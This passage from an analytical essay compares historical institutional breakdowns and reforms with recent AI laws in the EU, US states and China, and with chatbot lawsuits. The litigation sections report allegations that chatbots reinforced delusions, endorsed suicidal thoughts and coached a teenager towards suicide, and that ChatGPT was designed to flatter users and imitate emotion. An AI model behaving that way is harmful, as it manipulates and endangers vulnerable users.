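Germany's first democracy collapsed over about three years. When the Great Depression reached the country, the governing coalition quarrelled over unemployment insurance and resigned in March 1930. President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Heinrich Brüning as chancellor without a majority in the Reichstag, the elected parliament. Brüning relied on Article 48 of the constitution, which let the president issue emergency decrees when public order was in serious danger.

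As a safeguard, Article 48 let the Reichstag cancel any decree, which it did in July 1930. Hindenburg then dissolved the Reichstag and reissued the measures, and in the election that followed the Nazis rose from 12 seats to 107. After that the Social Democrats, the largest party, mostly let Brüning's decrees stand for fear of something worse. The Reichstag passed 98 laws in 1930 and only five in 1932, while the number of emergency decrees rose from five to 66. Through conversion, an emergency power had become the normal way of making law well before Hitler held office, without any amendment to Article 48.

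Other safeguards also failed. In July 1932 Chancellor Franz von Papen used a decree to remove the government of Prussia, Germany's largest state, which commanded the country's biggest police force. The Prussian ministers went to court rather than resist. In October the court found the removal partly unlawful but left Papen's people in control of the police.

Hindenburg made Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933. An arsonist set fire to the Reichstag building on 27 February, and a decree the next day suspended free speech, free assembly and protection against arbitrary arrest. On 23 March, 52 days after Hitler took office, the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act, which let the cabinet make laws by itself, even laws that departed from the constitution. By mid-July the Nazis were the only legal party.

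The vote on the Enabling Act was 444 to 94, with stormtroopers in the hall. Many Communist deputies and some Social Democrats were absent because the police had arrested them or driven them into hiding. The Act needed two-thirds of the votes cast, and it would still have had almost 69% if all 109 absent deputies had voted against it. With all of them voting, however, it would have fallen well short without the Catholic Centre Party's more than 70 votes. The Centre's leaders voted for it partly because Hitler had promised to respect the Church.

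The appearance of legality mattered because Hitler needed other people to obey him. In March 1920, nationalist politicians and soldiers seized Berlin by force. Workers went on strike, senior officials refused to carry out orders, and the coup collapsed within days. In 1933, officials and judges received instructions that looked lawful, and most complied. Workers had also lost much of their leverage. Around six million Germans were unemployed in 1932, and union leaders doubted that a general strike could succeed when so many people wanted the strikers' jobs. Historians disagree about whether resistance would have worked.

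The Reichstag still met occasionally after 1933, mainly to hear Hitler speak, and the Nazis never formally repealed the Weimar constitution, but neither limited the government's power any longer. The regime persecuted political opponents and Jews first, and went on to murder millions of people. West Germans got a working parliament back in 1949, after Germany lost the Second World War.

### The Black Death

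The plague that reached Europe in 1347 killed between 30% and 50% of its people. Labour became scarce, so the survivors could ask for better terms. Many of them were serfs, whom the law tied to a lord's land. Over the following centuries, serfdom declined in western Europe and became stricter in the east.

Nagar and Eaves (2026) take their explanation in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, from *Why Nations Fail* by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. They write that eastern lords used their power to hold down workers' pay and western lords did not. The claim about western lords is wrong for England. Its Statute of Labourers of 1351 tried to freeze wages in nearly every occupation and threatened to imprison workers who changed jobs, according to an essay from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. The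 statute failed because the authorities could not enforce it. Landowners needed workers badly enough to pay more than the legal wage, and a runaway serf could find someone to hire him without asking questions.

English lords were no kinder than eastern ones, and they controlled Parliament, but they lost their hold on serfs because they competed with one another for workers. Eastern lords had fewer towns and weaker kings to contend with, and cooperated better in returning runaways. No English statute ever abolished serfdom. People gradually stopped enforcing it, and it had mostly disappeared by about 1500, while in Russia it lasted until 1861. The plague was probably only one cause among several, since serfdom tightened in eastern Europe over two centuries in which much else changed, including a growing trade in grain that lords wanted cheap labour to produce.

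### Applying the plague to AI

Nagar and Eaves think AI will widen the differences between countries' institutions in the same way. They give four reasons:

- AI affects many sectors, each of them differently, so countries will adapt in ways that suit their own economies.
- It moves faster than the law, so whatever rules a country already has will shape its response. When deepfakes appeared, American platforms took down those that people reported as breaches of copyright and left up those that people reported as breaches of privacy, because only copyright law obliged them to act.
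- Access is very unequal. The United States and China hold over 80% of the world's AI supercomputing power, and 2.2 billion people are not even online.
- Governments disagree about what AI is. The United Arab Emirates sees a route to industrialisation and appointed a minister for AI. Britain worried about severe harms and set up an institute to test models.

They infer from this that institutions will generally diverge more the faster AI improves and the fewer places control it. If progress is slow and the technology spreads widely, governments will have time to copy what works elsewhere.

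The American accident laws fit the slow half of the rule. Many states faced the same problem at about the same time and could study their neighbours' laws, and 43 of them adopted broadly similar systems within about ten years. The fast half is harder to judge, because rapid, concentrated progress could also make institutions more alike. This could happen if most countries had to buy AI from the same few suppliers and accept their terms, or if governments copied a rival's automated army for fear of losing to it. It is unclear which effect would be stronger, and the history of the plague is no evidence either way, because no single country controlled the plague the way one could control access to AI.

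Nagar and Eaves also predict that countries will diverge, but two countries could regulate AI quite differently and both keep their elections and courts in working order. Their advice is sensible whether or not institutions fail. They recommend that governments get closer to the people building the technology, collect data on how their citizens use it, and plan for several speeds of progress.

### How long the changes took

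| Case | Pressure begins | First formal response | Settlement or break | Time from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial accidents | 1842, the Farwell ruling | Liability reforms from 1885 | Compensation laws in 43 states, 1910–1920 | 68 to 78 years |
| Railways | Late 1860s, first bills in Congress | Interstate Commerce Act, 1887 | Power to set rates, 1906 | Nearly 40 years |
| Nuclear weapons: who controls the technology | August 1945 | Atomic Energy Act, August 1946 | Civilian commission takes over, January 1947 | 17 months |
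| Nuclear weapons: who may order war | August 1945 | War Powers Resolution, 1973 | Unsettled in 2026 | 28 years to the first response |
| Weimar Germany | March 1930 | Emergency decrees, July 1930 | Enabling Act, March 1933 | 3 years |
| Black Death: England | 1348 | Wage limits, 1349–1351 | Serfdom mostly gone by about 1500 | About 150 years |
| Black Death: eastern Europe | About 1350 | Varied by region | Serfdom entrenched by about 1600 | About 250 years |

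Some of these figures depend heavily on the starting date. Counting from 1885, when unions began to press for new liability laws, the first compensation law took 25 years rather than 68. But no reasonable choice of dates would make the accident or railway reforms quick. In both cases, Congress or the states passed laws long before anyone had solved the problem, so the date of the first statute is a poor guide to when people got relief.

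Most of the delay came before the main groups agreed on a remedy. Once employers, unions and insurers all wanted workers' compensation, most of the country adopted it within ten years. If AI helped people see their common interests sooner, or an accident forced them to, reform might take less time. It would have to take far less, since Germany lost its democracy in less than a sixth of the time Congress took to give a railway commission control over rates.

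### Why these cases are weak evidence about AI

Five cases are too few to support a general rule, and historians remember them because of how they ended. Historians write little about crises that institutions absorbed without trouble, or emergency decrees that later governments quietly withdrew. Weimar shows that leaders can destroy a democracy through steps that look legal, but it can't be used to estimate how often such attempts succeed.

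Hindsight also makes outcomes look inevitable. In *The Study of Critical Junctures*, the political scientists Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen complain that scholars use the term "critical juncture" casually. To show that a period qualifies, a researcher has to work out what else could plausibly have happened. This is easy for Weimar, because the Nazi vote fell from 37% to 33% between the two parliamentary elections of 1932, and Hindenburg could have refused to appoint Hitler.

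The alternatives are harder to see in the case of industrial accidents, because the final result seems so practical. Witt's *The Accidental Republic* describes several, including insurance cooperatives that workers ran and relief funds that employers set up. According to a review from the History Cooperative, Witt calls the period a critical juncture, in which American law could have developed in several directions. Nagar and Eaves are too quick to write that AI will "certainly" be another critical juncture, because a powerful technology may loosen the constraints on leaders or tighten them, and nobody can yet tell which AI will do.

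The older technologies also changed fairly little while people argued about them. Railways posed much the same problem in 1906 as in 1887, so a remedy that arrived 19 years late still addressed it. A legislature that took as long over AI would be regulating systems that companies had stopped using.

The greatest difference is that in all five cases rulers and owners needed people to work for and obey them. English lords gave way because they could not farm without labourers. American employers wanted peace with a workforce that could strike and sue. Farmers could vote against politicians who ignored railway rates, and the scientists who lobbied for civilian control had skills that the government still wanted. Even Hitler had to keep officials and soldiers on his side, which is why he had the Enabling Act passed.

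If those who fear disempowerment are right, AI could take that need away, and the most encouraging of these cases would then be the least relevant. The plague gave workers power by making them scarce, whereas AI that could do their jobs would have the opposite effect. The closest parallel in these five histories is Germany in 1932, when employers could replace almost anyone who went on strike and the unions did not call a strike.

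## How legislatures have written rules for AI

Congress took nearly forty years to bring American railway rates under effective control. The European Commission made the first major proposal for a comprehensive AI law only in April 2021, so it is too early to know how AI legislation will turn out. But enough AI legislation already exists for a first check of the prediction in Mahoney and Thelen's table that strong vetoes produce layering and drift.

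### Europe's law treats AI as a product

The Commission, the EU's executive, modelled its AI Act on the rules for goods such as lifts, toys and medical devices. Under those rules, a manufacturer checks the product against legal safety requirements, usually by following detailed technical standards, and then puts a CE mark on it. National authorities can inspect the product and order it off the market.

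The Act extended this procedure to "high-risk" AI, which means AI that keeps certain regulated products safe and AI that helps make sensitive decisions about people, such as in hiring, education and credit. Developers of high-risk AI must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. The Act also banned a few uses, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. This was layering, because the Act added new rules while the older product laws stayed in force. A law of this kind needs a majority in the European Parliament and the support of governments representing most of the EU's states and people, and both were easier to win over to a system they already knew.

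Product law relies on manufacturers knowing what their products are for. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can draft a contract, write a computer virus or comfort a teenager, and its developer can't list every use in advance. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, 19 months after the Commission's proposal. EU governments had already begun drafting rules for general-purpose systems, and Parliament added its own in June 2023. France, Germany and Italy then pressed for codes of conduct instead of strict duties for the models' developers, but negotiators agreed on binding rules that December.

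Developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training material. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also test it for serious dangers and report incidents. The Commission can change that threshold without a new law, which gives the rule some protection against drift.

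The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, 39 months after the Commission proposed it. Its bans applied from February 2025 and its duties for developers of general-purpose models from August 2025, although the Commission could not fine those developers until August 2026.

### The EU postpones its main duties

Most of the high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. European legislators took about eight months to postpone the duties, compared with 39 months to enact them. Developers of AI for sensitive decisions now have until 2 December 2027, and developers of high-risk AI in products have until 2 August 2028.

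Their stated reason was that the technical standards and the national authorities meant to supervise the rules were both late. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, and without a standard a small company would have to guess what an inspector would accept. The standards did exist in draft. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* described several that had gone out for public comment in spring 2026 and others in the final stages of approval.

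The Commission had wanted the duties to start once it confirmed that the standards were ready, or by the new dates at the latest. Parliament and the governments made the duties start on those dates instead. That was sensible, given Capoccia's warning about letting those in charge decide when a reform happens.

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the Omnibus kept the bans and the duties for general-purpose AI that already applied. It also added a ban on AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. For machinery, it moved the AI requirements out of the Act and into the existing machinery law, to which the Commission must add equivalent protections by August 2028. But companies that previously had to ensure that employees who work with AI understood it well enough now only have to take measures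 to support their learning.

The least noticed provision, which may matter most, exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin. A company that has lawfully sold even one unit by then can keep selling that model without meeting the duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Each month of delay therefore lets more systems onto the market that may never have to comply.

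In the meantime, an employer who uses AI to screen job applicants is subject mainly to older laws on discrimination and data protection. If those laws protect applicants less well as software takes over the screening, that is drift, even though the EU has already passed a law to address the problem.

### American states start with disclosure

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, introduced a milder bill, SB 53, in January 2025. Experts convened by Newsom then recommended disclosure rules, and Wiener added them to the bill that summer. SB 53 took effect as law on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who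 raise concerns. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) calls it the first state law to require standardised disclosures of this kind.

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes the final law as narrower and less punitive than the bill the legislature had passed.

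One of the amendments changed which companies the law covers. The first version based coverage on the cost of the computing used to train a model, while the final one applies to companies with revenue above $500 million (National Law Review, *New York's RAISE Act*, 2026). A cost threshold would have missed more models as training became cheaper. A revenue threshold avoids that problem but leaves out a new company with a dangerous model and few customers. New York also created an office in its financial regulator that can write further rules, so the state may be able to correct some mistakes without new legislation.

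Both states used layering, adding duties for a handful of companies while leaving ordinary liability law unchanged. Colorado tried something more ambitious and then abandoned it.

### The Colorado law that never took effect

In May 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American law on the use of AI in decisions about jobs, housing, credit and similar matters. It required developers and users of such systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations, and the legislature later delayed its start from February to June 2026.

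In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to stop the law, and the US Department of Justice joined the case on xAI's side. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April while the case continued. Four days later, legislators introduced a replacement. It passed the House 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). Polis signed it on 14 May, completing the displacement of the old law less than two weeks after the new bill was introduced.

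Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) report in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* that the amendment removed the duty of reasonable care, the compulsory risk management programmes and the annual impact assessments. From January 2027, companies must instead tell people when software materially influences an important decision about them. Someone who gets a bad result can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider, as far as this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the software and must look at the underlying evidence without defaulting to the software's answer. This is a good definition of human review because it excludes the physician in the earlier example who spends 72 seconds on each prescription.

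But people get this review only if they ask for it after something has gone wrong. Under the old law, a company would have had to look for discrimination before it harmed anyone. An applicant can't easily detect discrimination from one rejection, and only the company can compare thousands of them. Only the state attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation first. People can still sue under the state's ordinary discrimination law, and the court divides responsibility between the developer and the company that used the system.

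The new law covers more kinds of software than the old one, including simple programs that only check whether an answer falls within a set range. In the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, its sponsors presented it as the product of years of work to find the right approach.

### Attempts to override the states

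Federal law can pre-empt, or replace, state law, while a moratorium only stops states from acting for a time. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules, but the Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Budget bills need only a simple majority in the Senate. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, noted that other attempts would probably need 60 votes. Supporters of pre-emption failed again later that year when they tried to attach it to a defence bill.

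President Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 set up a Department of Justice task force to challenge those laws in court and threatened states with the loss of some broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The commission's move was an attempt at conversion. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no power to override state law. By the end of November no attempt at pre-emption had produced a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

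The executive branch still got some of what it wanted when Colorado gave up its law before any court had decided whether it was valid. A lawsuit can lead a state to drop a rule if defending the rule would burden the state more than replacing it.

In Congress, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sought a compromise with a June 2026 draft that would have suspended some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The narrower FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July. It would require risk assessments, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside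 audits and incident reporting. Risk transparency and incident reporting are central to the California and New York laws.

In November Trahan proposed making the federal rules a floor, so that stricter state laws would survive. If a federal law required developers to report serious incidents within a week, New York's 72-hour limit would remain in force, but the federal deadline would replace California's 15-day limit. A state law that required faster reports but covered fewer companies would be harder to compare with the federal law, and Congress would have to say who decides which is stricter.

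### What the November elections change

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026 and take control in January. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) puts them at 256 seats in the House and 55 in the Senate, and predicts hearings, subpoenas and many more bills in Congress and the states. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports that the Democrats' planned bills cover data centres as well as AI systems. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

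Hashim (2026) predicts in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that a stronger bill, with compulsory testing and approval of the most powerful models, will pass in the first few months of 2027. Democrats would need only about five Republican senators to end debate. Overriding a presidential veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, or roughly 12 Republican senators and 34 Republican representatives. Hashim thinks Trump may sign such a bill because the election defeat will make him doubt his advisers and because AI companies are softening their opposition. That is possible, but it depends on guesses about how Trump will react, and he can still veto the bill.

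The elections have made another attempt to abolish state AI laws outright much less likely to succeed. Voters also replaced legislators, as the theory of gradual change assumes they can. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that Democrats cannot wait for the 2028 presidential election. They may have to wait if she is wrong about the president's willingness to sign legislation.

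### China, with fewer vetoes

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reports that the draft covers running restricted models abroad but not foreigners' access to them through websites and apps, and exempts technology that is already public. The list was still a draft in early December. Even so, companies had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026).

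China's regulators can finish a rule quickly. They published draft rules for public chatbots and other generative AI services in April 2023, and the final version took effect that August. Companies still had some influence. The draft would have made them guarantee that training data was accurate, but the final version only required them to take effective measures to improve its accuracy.

Speed of this kind is weak evidence that an institution works in the sense used here. Chinese citizens can't vote out the officials who write the rules and have few ways to make them correct a bad rule. A ministry that can impose a restriction in months can also lift it, or use it against its critics, just as fast.

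### From proposal to binding effect

| Law | Proposal and effect | Months | AI at the start | AI at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU bans | April 2021 to February 2025 | 45 | GPT-3 wrote fluent text but often failed at simple reasoning | Models reasoned step by step and solved hard competition mathematics |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | April 2021 to August 2025 | 51 | As above | Experimental models had just reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad |
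| EU duties for AI in sensitive decisions | April 2021 to December 2027 | 79 (first plan: 63) | As above | Not yet known |
| California, SB 53 | January 2025 to January 2026 | 12 | Early reasoning models; unreliable agents | Agents finished some programming tasks that take people hours |
| New York, RAISE Act | March 2025 to January 2027 | 22 | Much as in January 2025 | By October 2026, agents also completed many research tasks that take people hours |
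| Colorado, both acts | April 2024 to January 2027 | 33 | Chatbots passed professional exams but could do little on their own | As for New York |
| US federal pre-emption | May 2025, no statute by December 2026 | 19 so far | Coding agents were becoming useful | As for New York |
| China, generative AI services | April 2023 to August 2023 | 4 | GPT-4 was a month old | Little had changed |

These figures depend on the starting point. California's law took 23 months if the count begins with the bill that Newsom vetoed, and the EU's rules for general-purpose models took about 26 months counting from Parliament's vote in June 2023. The laws also differ in scope. California wrote disclosure rules for a few companies, while the EU wrote a code for thousands of companies in 27 countries, so the table can't show that California's legislature is more efficient.

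AI improved during every process except the Chinese one. This matters less for some rules than for others. The case for banning the scoring of citizens' behaviour doesn't depend on how good the model is, but requiring a person to supervise the system may have little effect once it makes thousands of decisions an hour.

### Whether the prediction held

Most of the laws fit the prediction that strong vetoes lead to layering. The EU, California and New York added duties alongside older laws, and Congress did not replace any major statute with an AI code. People who wanted rules but could not get them from Congress went to the states, as Galvin and Hacker's work on drift would suggest. Opponents of the rules also moved from Congress to the White House and the courts.

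This was an easy test, however, because there were hardly any AI laws to displace, so almost any new one was bound to be layering. China's export controls also look like layering, although the table predicts other modes where vetoes are weak. Britain fits the table badly too, since weak vetoes allow a government to act quickly but don't make it want to. Its government has a large majority and promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models, but it had not published a bill by the end of 2025.

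Colorado is the clearest case of displacement. Its 2024 act had never taken effect, so no company had made long-term investments in complying with it and no applicant had won a case under it. Few people had anything to lose when it was displaced. In Europe, too, legislators postponed duties that had not started and left the main duties already in force unchanged. These two cases suggest, but don't establish, that a long wait before a law takes effect gives opponents their best chance to change it. Legislators who want a law to last could bring some of its duties into force early, even if only modest ones.

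### Two readings of delay

Delay can improve a law. If the EU had passed the Commission's 2021 text within a year, the Act would have had no proper rules for the models that later mattered most. Newsom's veto gave California time to consult experts and write a law that New York could copy. Enforcing the EU's high-risk duties before standards were ready might have rewarded good lawyers more than safe products.

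Critics doubt that legislatures are delaying AI rules only to learn more. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), EPIC objects that the new act repeals much of the old one and postpones its start again. In *Governing AI Decision-Making*, Mark and Morison (2025) found that the United States, the EU and China all moved towards softer regulation after 2024, though they had begun with different concerns. If the delays were only for learning, some rules would probably have become stricter as AI improved. A few changes were stricter, such as the EU's ban on sexual images, but most made compliance easier.

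The best way to tell whether legislators were learning or giving way is to look at what they did with the extra time. Colorado's legislators removed duties before anyone had tried them, so they had no evidence from practice that the duties failed. That looks more like giving way than learning, even if some of the duties would have proved clumsy. The European delay is easier to defend because it had a specific cause that people are working to remove, though a second postponement in 2027 would be much harder to justify.

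Legislators have also had poor information about how long they had to act. Mark and Morison quote Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, who said in 2025 that officials negotiating the EU's current budget had expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050, and that they now expected it in 2026. A three-year legislative process that would be reasonable under the earlier forecast is reckless under the new one.

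### What a count of laws leaves out

Counts of American AI laws can include laws that are not in force. A count in 2025 would have included Colorado's act, which never bound any company. New York's law has appeared in such counts since December 2025 but had still not taken effect a year later. Counts also give equal weight to a law enforced by an inspectorate and one that depends on an attorney general with many other duties.

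Even when a duty applies, public bodies may not fulfil it. Mark and Morison report that the Dutch public register listed only 5% of the AI systems that government organisations said they had. Britain's mandatory standard for publishing details of the algorithms its government uses had produced only a small number of fairly basic entries. Both governments had transparency policies, but a citizen who wanted to know whether software had judged her claim would often have found nothing.

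To learn whether a law works, researchers would need to know how many investigators enforce it, how often they find violations, what happens to violators and whether the people harmed get a remedy. For Colorado, the most useful figures from 2027 will be how many people ask a human to reconsider an automated refusal and how many of them get a different answer.

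## How courts and agencies have applied existing law to AI

Legislatures had put few binding AI rules into effect by 2026, but people harmed by AI could already turn to existing law. A bereaved parent can sue a chatbot company under rules that judges developed for power tools. A state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, can use a law against misleading advertisements. These cases are examples of conversion, and they also test whether an ordinary person can enforce a right against some of the world's richest companies.

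### Whether a chatbot is a product

In an ordinary negligence case, an injured person must prove that somebody was careless, but product liability removes that burden. In 1963 California's supreme court held that the maker of a power tool could owe an injured user compensation even if nobody had been careless, and most states later adopted similar rules. The user must still show that the product had a defect, such as a dangerous design or a missing warning, and that the defect caused the injury.

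Courts have usually refused to treat words as products. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim from two people who became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. Chatbots are harder to classify, because a company designs and sells the software but its output is mostly words.

Megan Garcia brought the best-known case in October 2024, suing Character Technologies, its founders and Google, which had once employed the founders and had supplied the company with computing services. Her son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February, aged 14, after using the company's app, Character.AI, for ten months. The app's chatbots imitate fictional characters. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised her allegations that the app was rated for ages 12 and over, that many of its characters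 insisted they were real people, and that her son became addicted within a couple of months.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product only where a claim concerned its design, not the ideas its characters expressed. Failing to check users' ages, for example, could be a defect. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. She also let Garcia argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component.

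The companies had argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the whole case. Conway replied that she was not prepared "at this stage" to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. In its summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the free-speech group FIRE calls her analysis of the issue cursory.

The ruling decided less than many accounts imply. At this stage, a judge assumes that the allegations are true and asks only whether the law would then offer a remedy, so Conway did not find that the app was defective or that it caused the boy's death. FIRE notes that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed to settle this and several similar cases. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, found no admission of liability in the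 court filings, and the companies did not disclose the terms. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). No jury heard the evidence, and one trial judge's preliminary ruling does not bind other courts.

Lawyers disagree about whether Conway's distinction can survive. *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* presents the decision as a sign that existing law is flexible enough to deal with harm from AI. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on his law blog, Eric Goldman calls the distinction nonsensical because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He also argued that a missing age check could not be a defect because the First Amendment prevented governments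 from requiring one. The Supreme Court weakened that argument a month after Conway's ruling, when it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites.

The distinction seems workable for features such as age checks and alerts to parents, which do not depend on any particular sentence the chatbot produces. It is much harder to apply to a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users, which is part of the design but appears only in its replies.

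In October 2025, before any court had ordered it to change its product, Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. By then it faced pressure from both the lawsuits and federal regulators, who were investigating children's use of chatbots. The families' lawyers worried about how the company would enforce the ban and how it would affect teenagers who had grown dependent on the characters.

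### The cases against OpenAI

Plaintiffs soon brought similar claims against OpenAI over ChatGPT. In the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the Superior Court of California considered a request to put suits from different counties before one judge, and it coordinated twelve cases, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. OpenAI has denied responsibility in the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose family say the chatbot coached him towards suicide.

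OpenAI also disputes the legal theory in three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, the company argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot's maker is not liable when a criminal misuses factual information. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* also reports OpenAI's argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned. If other judges agree that ChatGPT is not a product, Conway's approach may not spread far beyond her court.

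In July 2026 a judge refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit over false statements that Google's AI had made about him, as Claims Journal reported in *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). A company that claims free-speech protection for its chatbot's words comes close to admitting that it is the speaker, which could make the company easier to sue for defamation. Goldman thinks this may be why the defendants in Garcia's case relied on their users' right to receive the words, without saying whose words they were.

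### Consumer protection suits by the states

State attorneys general can avoid some of these difficulties. Every state has a law against unfair or deceptive business practices, and most of these laws date from the 1960s and 1970s. A state suing under one usually has to show that a company's claims were likely to mislead customers. It does not have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death or that a chatbot is a product.

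Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the state's demands include an order to stop describing ChatGPT as safe and limits on collecting children's data. Florida also asks the court to declare the marketing and distribution of ChatGPT a public nuisance. Judges developed public nuisance law for problems such as blocked roads and polluted rivers, and states have since used it against tobacco and opioid companies with mixed success. In the complaint (2026), the Florida Attorney General stresses that OpenAI's valuation rose from about $17 billion to more than $850 billion in under four years, and contends that the company did not earn this success.

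On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, compared the complaints, which share lawyers and long identical passages. The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. As evidence they cite ChatGPT's age rating, safeguards that users could easily get around, and an unfulfilled promise to devote more of the company's computing power to safety research. They also allege that OpenAI designed its models to flatter users and imitate emotion so that people would depend on them.

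Some of the claims go well beyond chatbots. The states accuse OpenAI of releasing "cyberhacking agents" (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026), and Iowa has a separate claim about how the company tested autonomous agents. Iowa's claim would apply a law against deceiving shoppers to how a laboratory runs its experiments, a much bolder use of that law than applying it to an advertisement.

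These allegations were untested when the states filed them. OpenAI responded that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). All but one of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and the group is much smaller than the 42 who sued Facebook's owner, Meta, in 2023. But Meta settled claims about children's safety in August 2026, and Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, sees the new suits as extending the campaign against Meta to AI.

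With Florida's case, nine state courts may now consider many of the same claims and reach different conclusions. Employers in the early twentieth century came to support workers' compensation partly because lawsuits had become unpredictable. OpenAI's call for industry-wide policies could be an early sign of a similar shift, although a company facing nine states in court would probably call for such policies anyway.

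### Copyright

The copyright cases depend on fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission. Judges developed it in the nineteenth century, and Congress wrote it into statute in 1976. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

Two federal judges in San Francisco applied this rule to language models in June 2025. William Alsup held that Anthropic's training of its models on books was fair use, because the models learned from the books to produce something different, but that Anthropic had no right to keep a permanent library of more than seven million pirated copies. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the writers who sued it had offered little evidence of harm to their sales. He added that training on books without permission would often be unlawful, since a model could flood the market with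 competing works. That February, Judge Stephanos Bibas in Delaware had rejected a fair-use defence from Ross Intelligence, which had copied Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a rival research tool.

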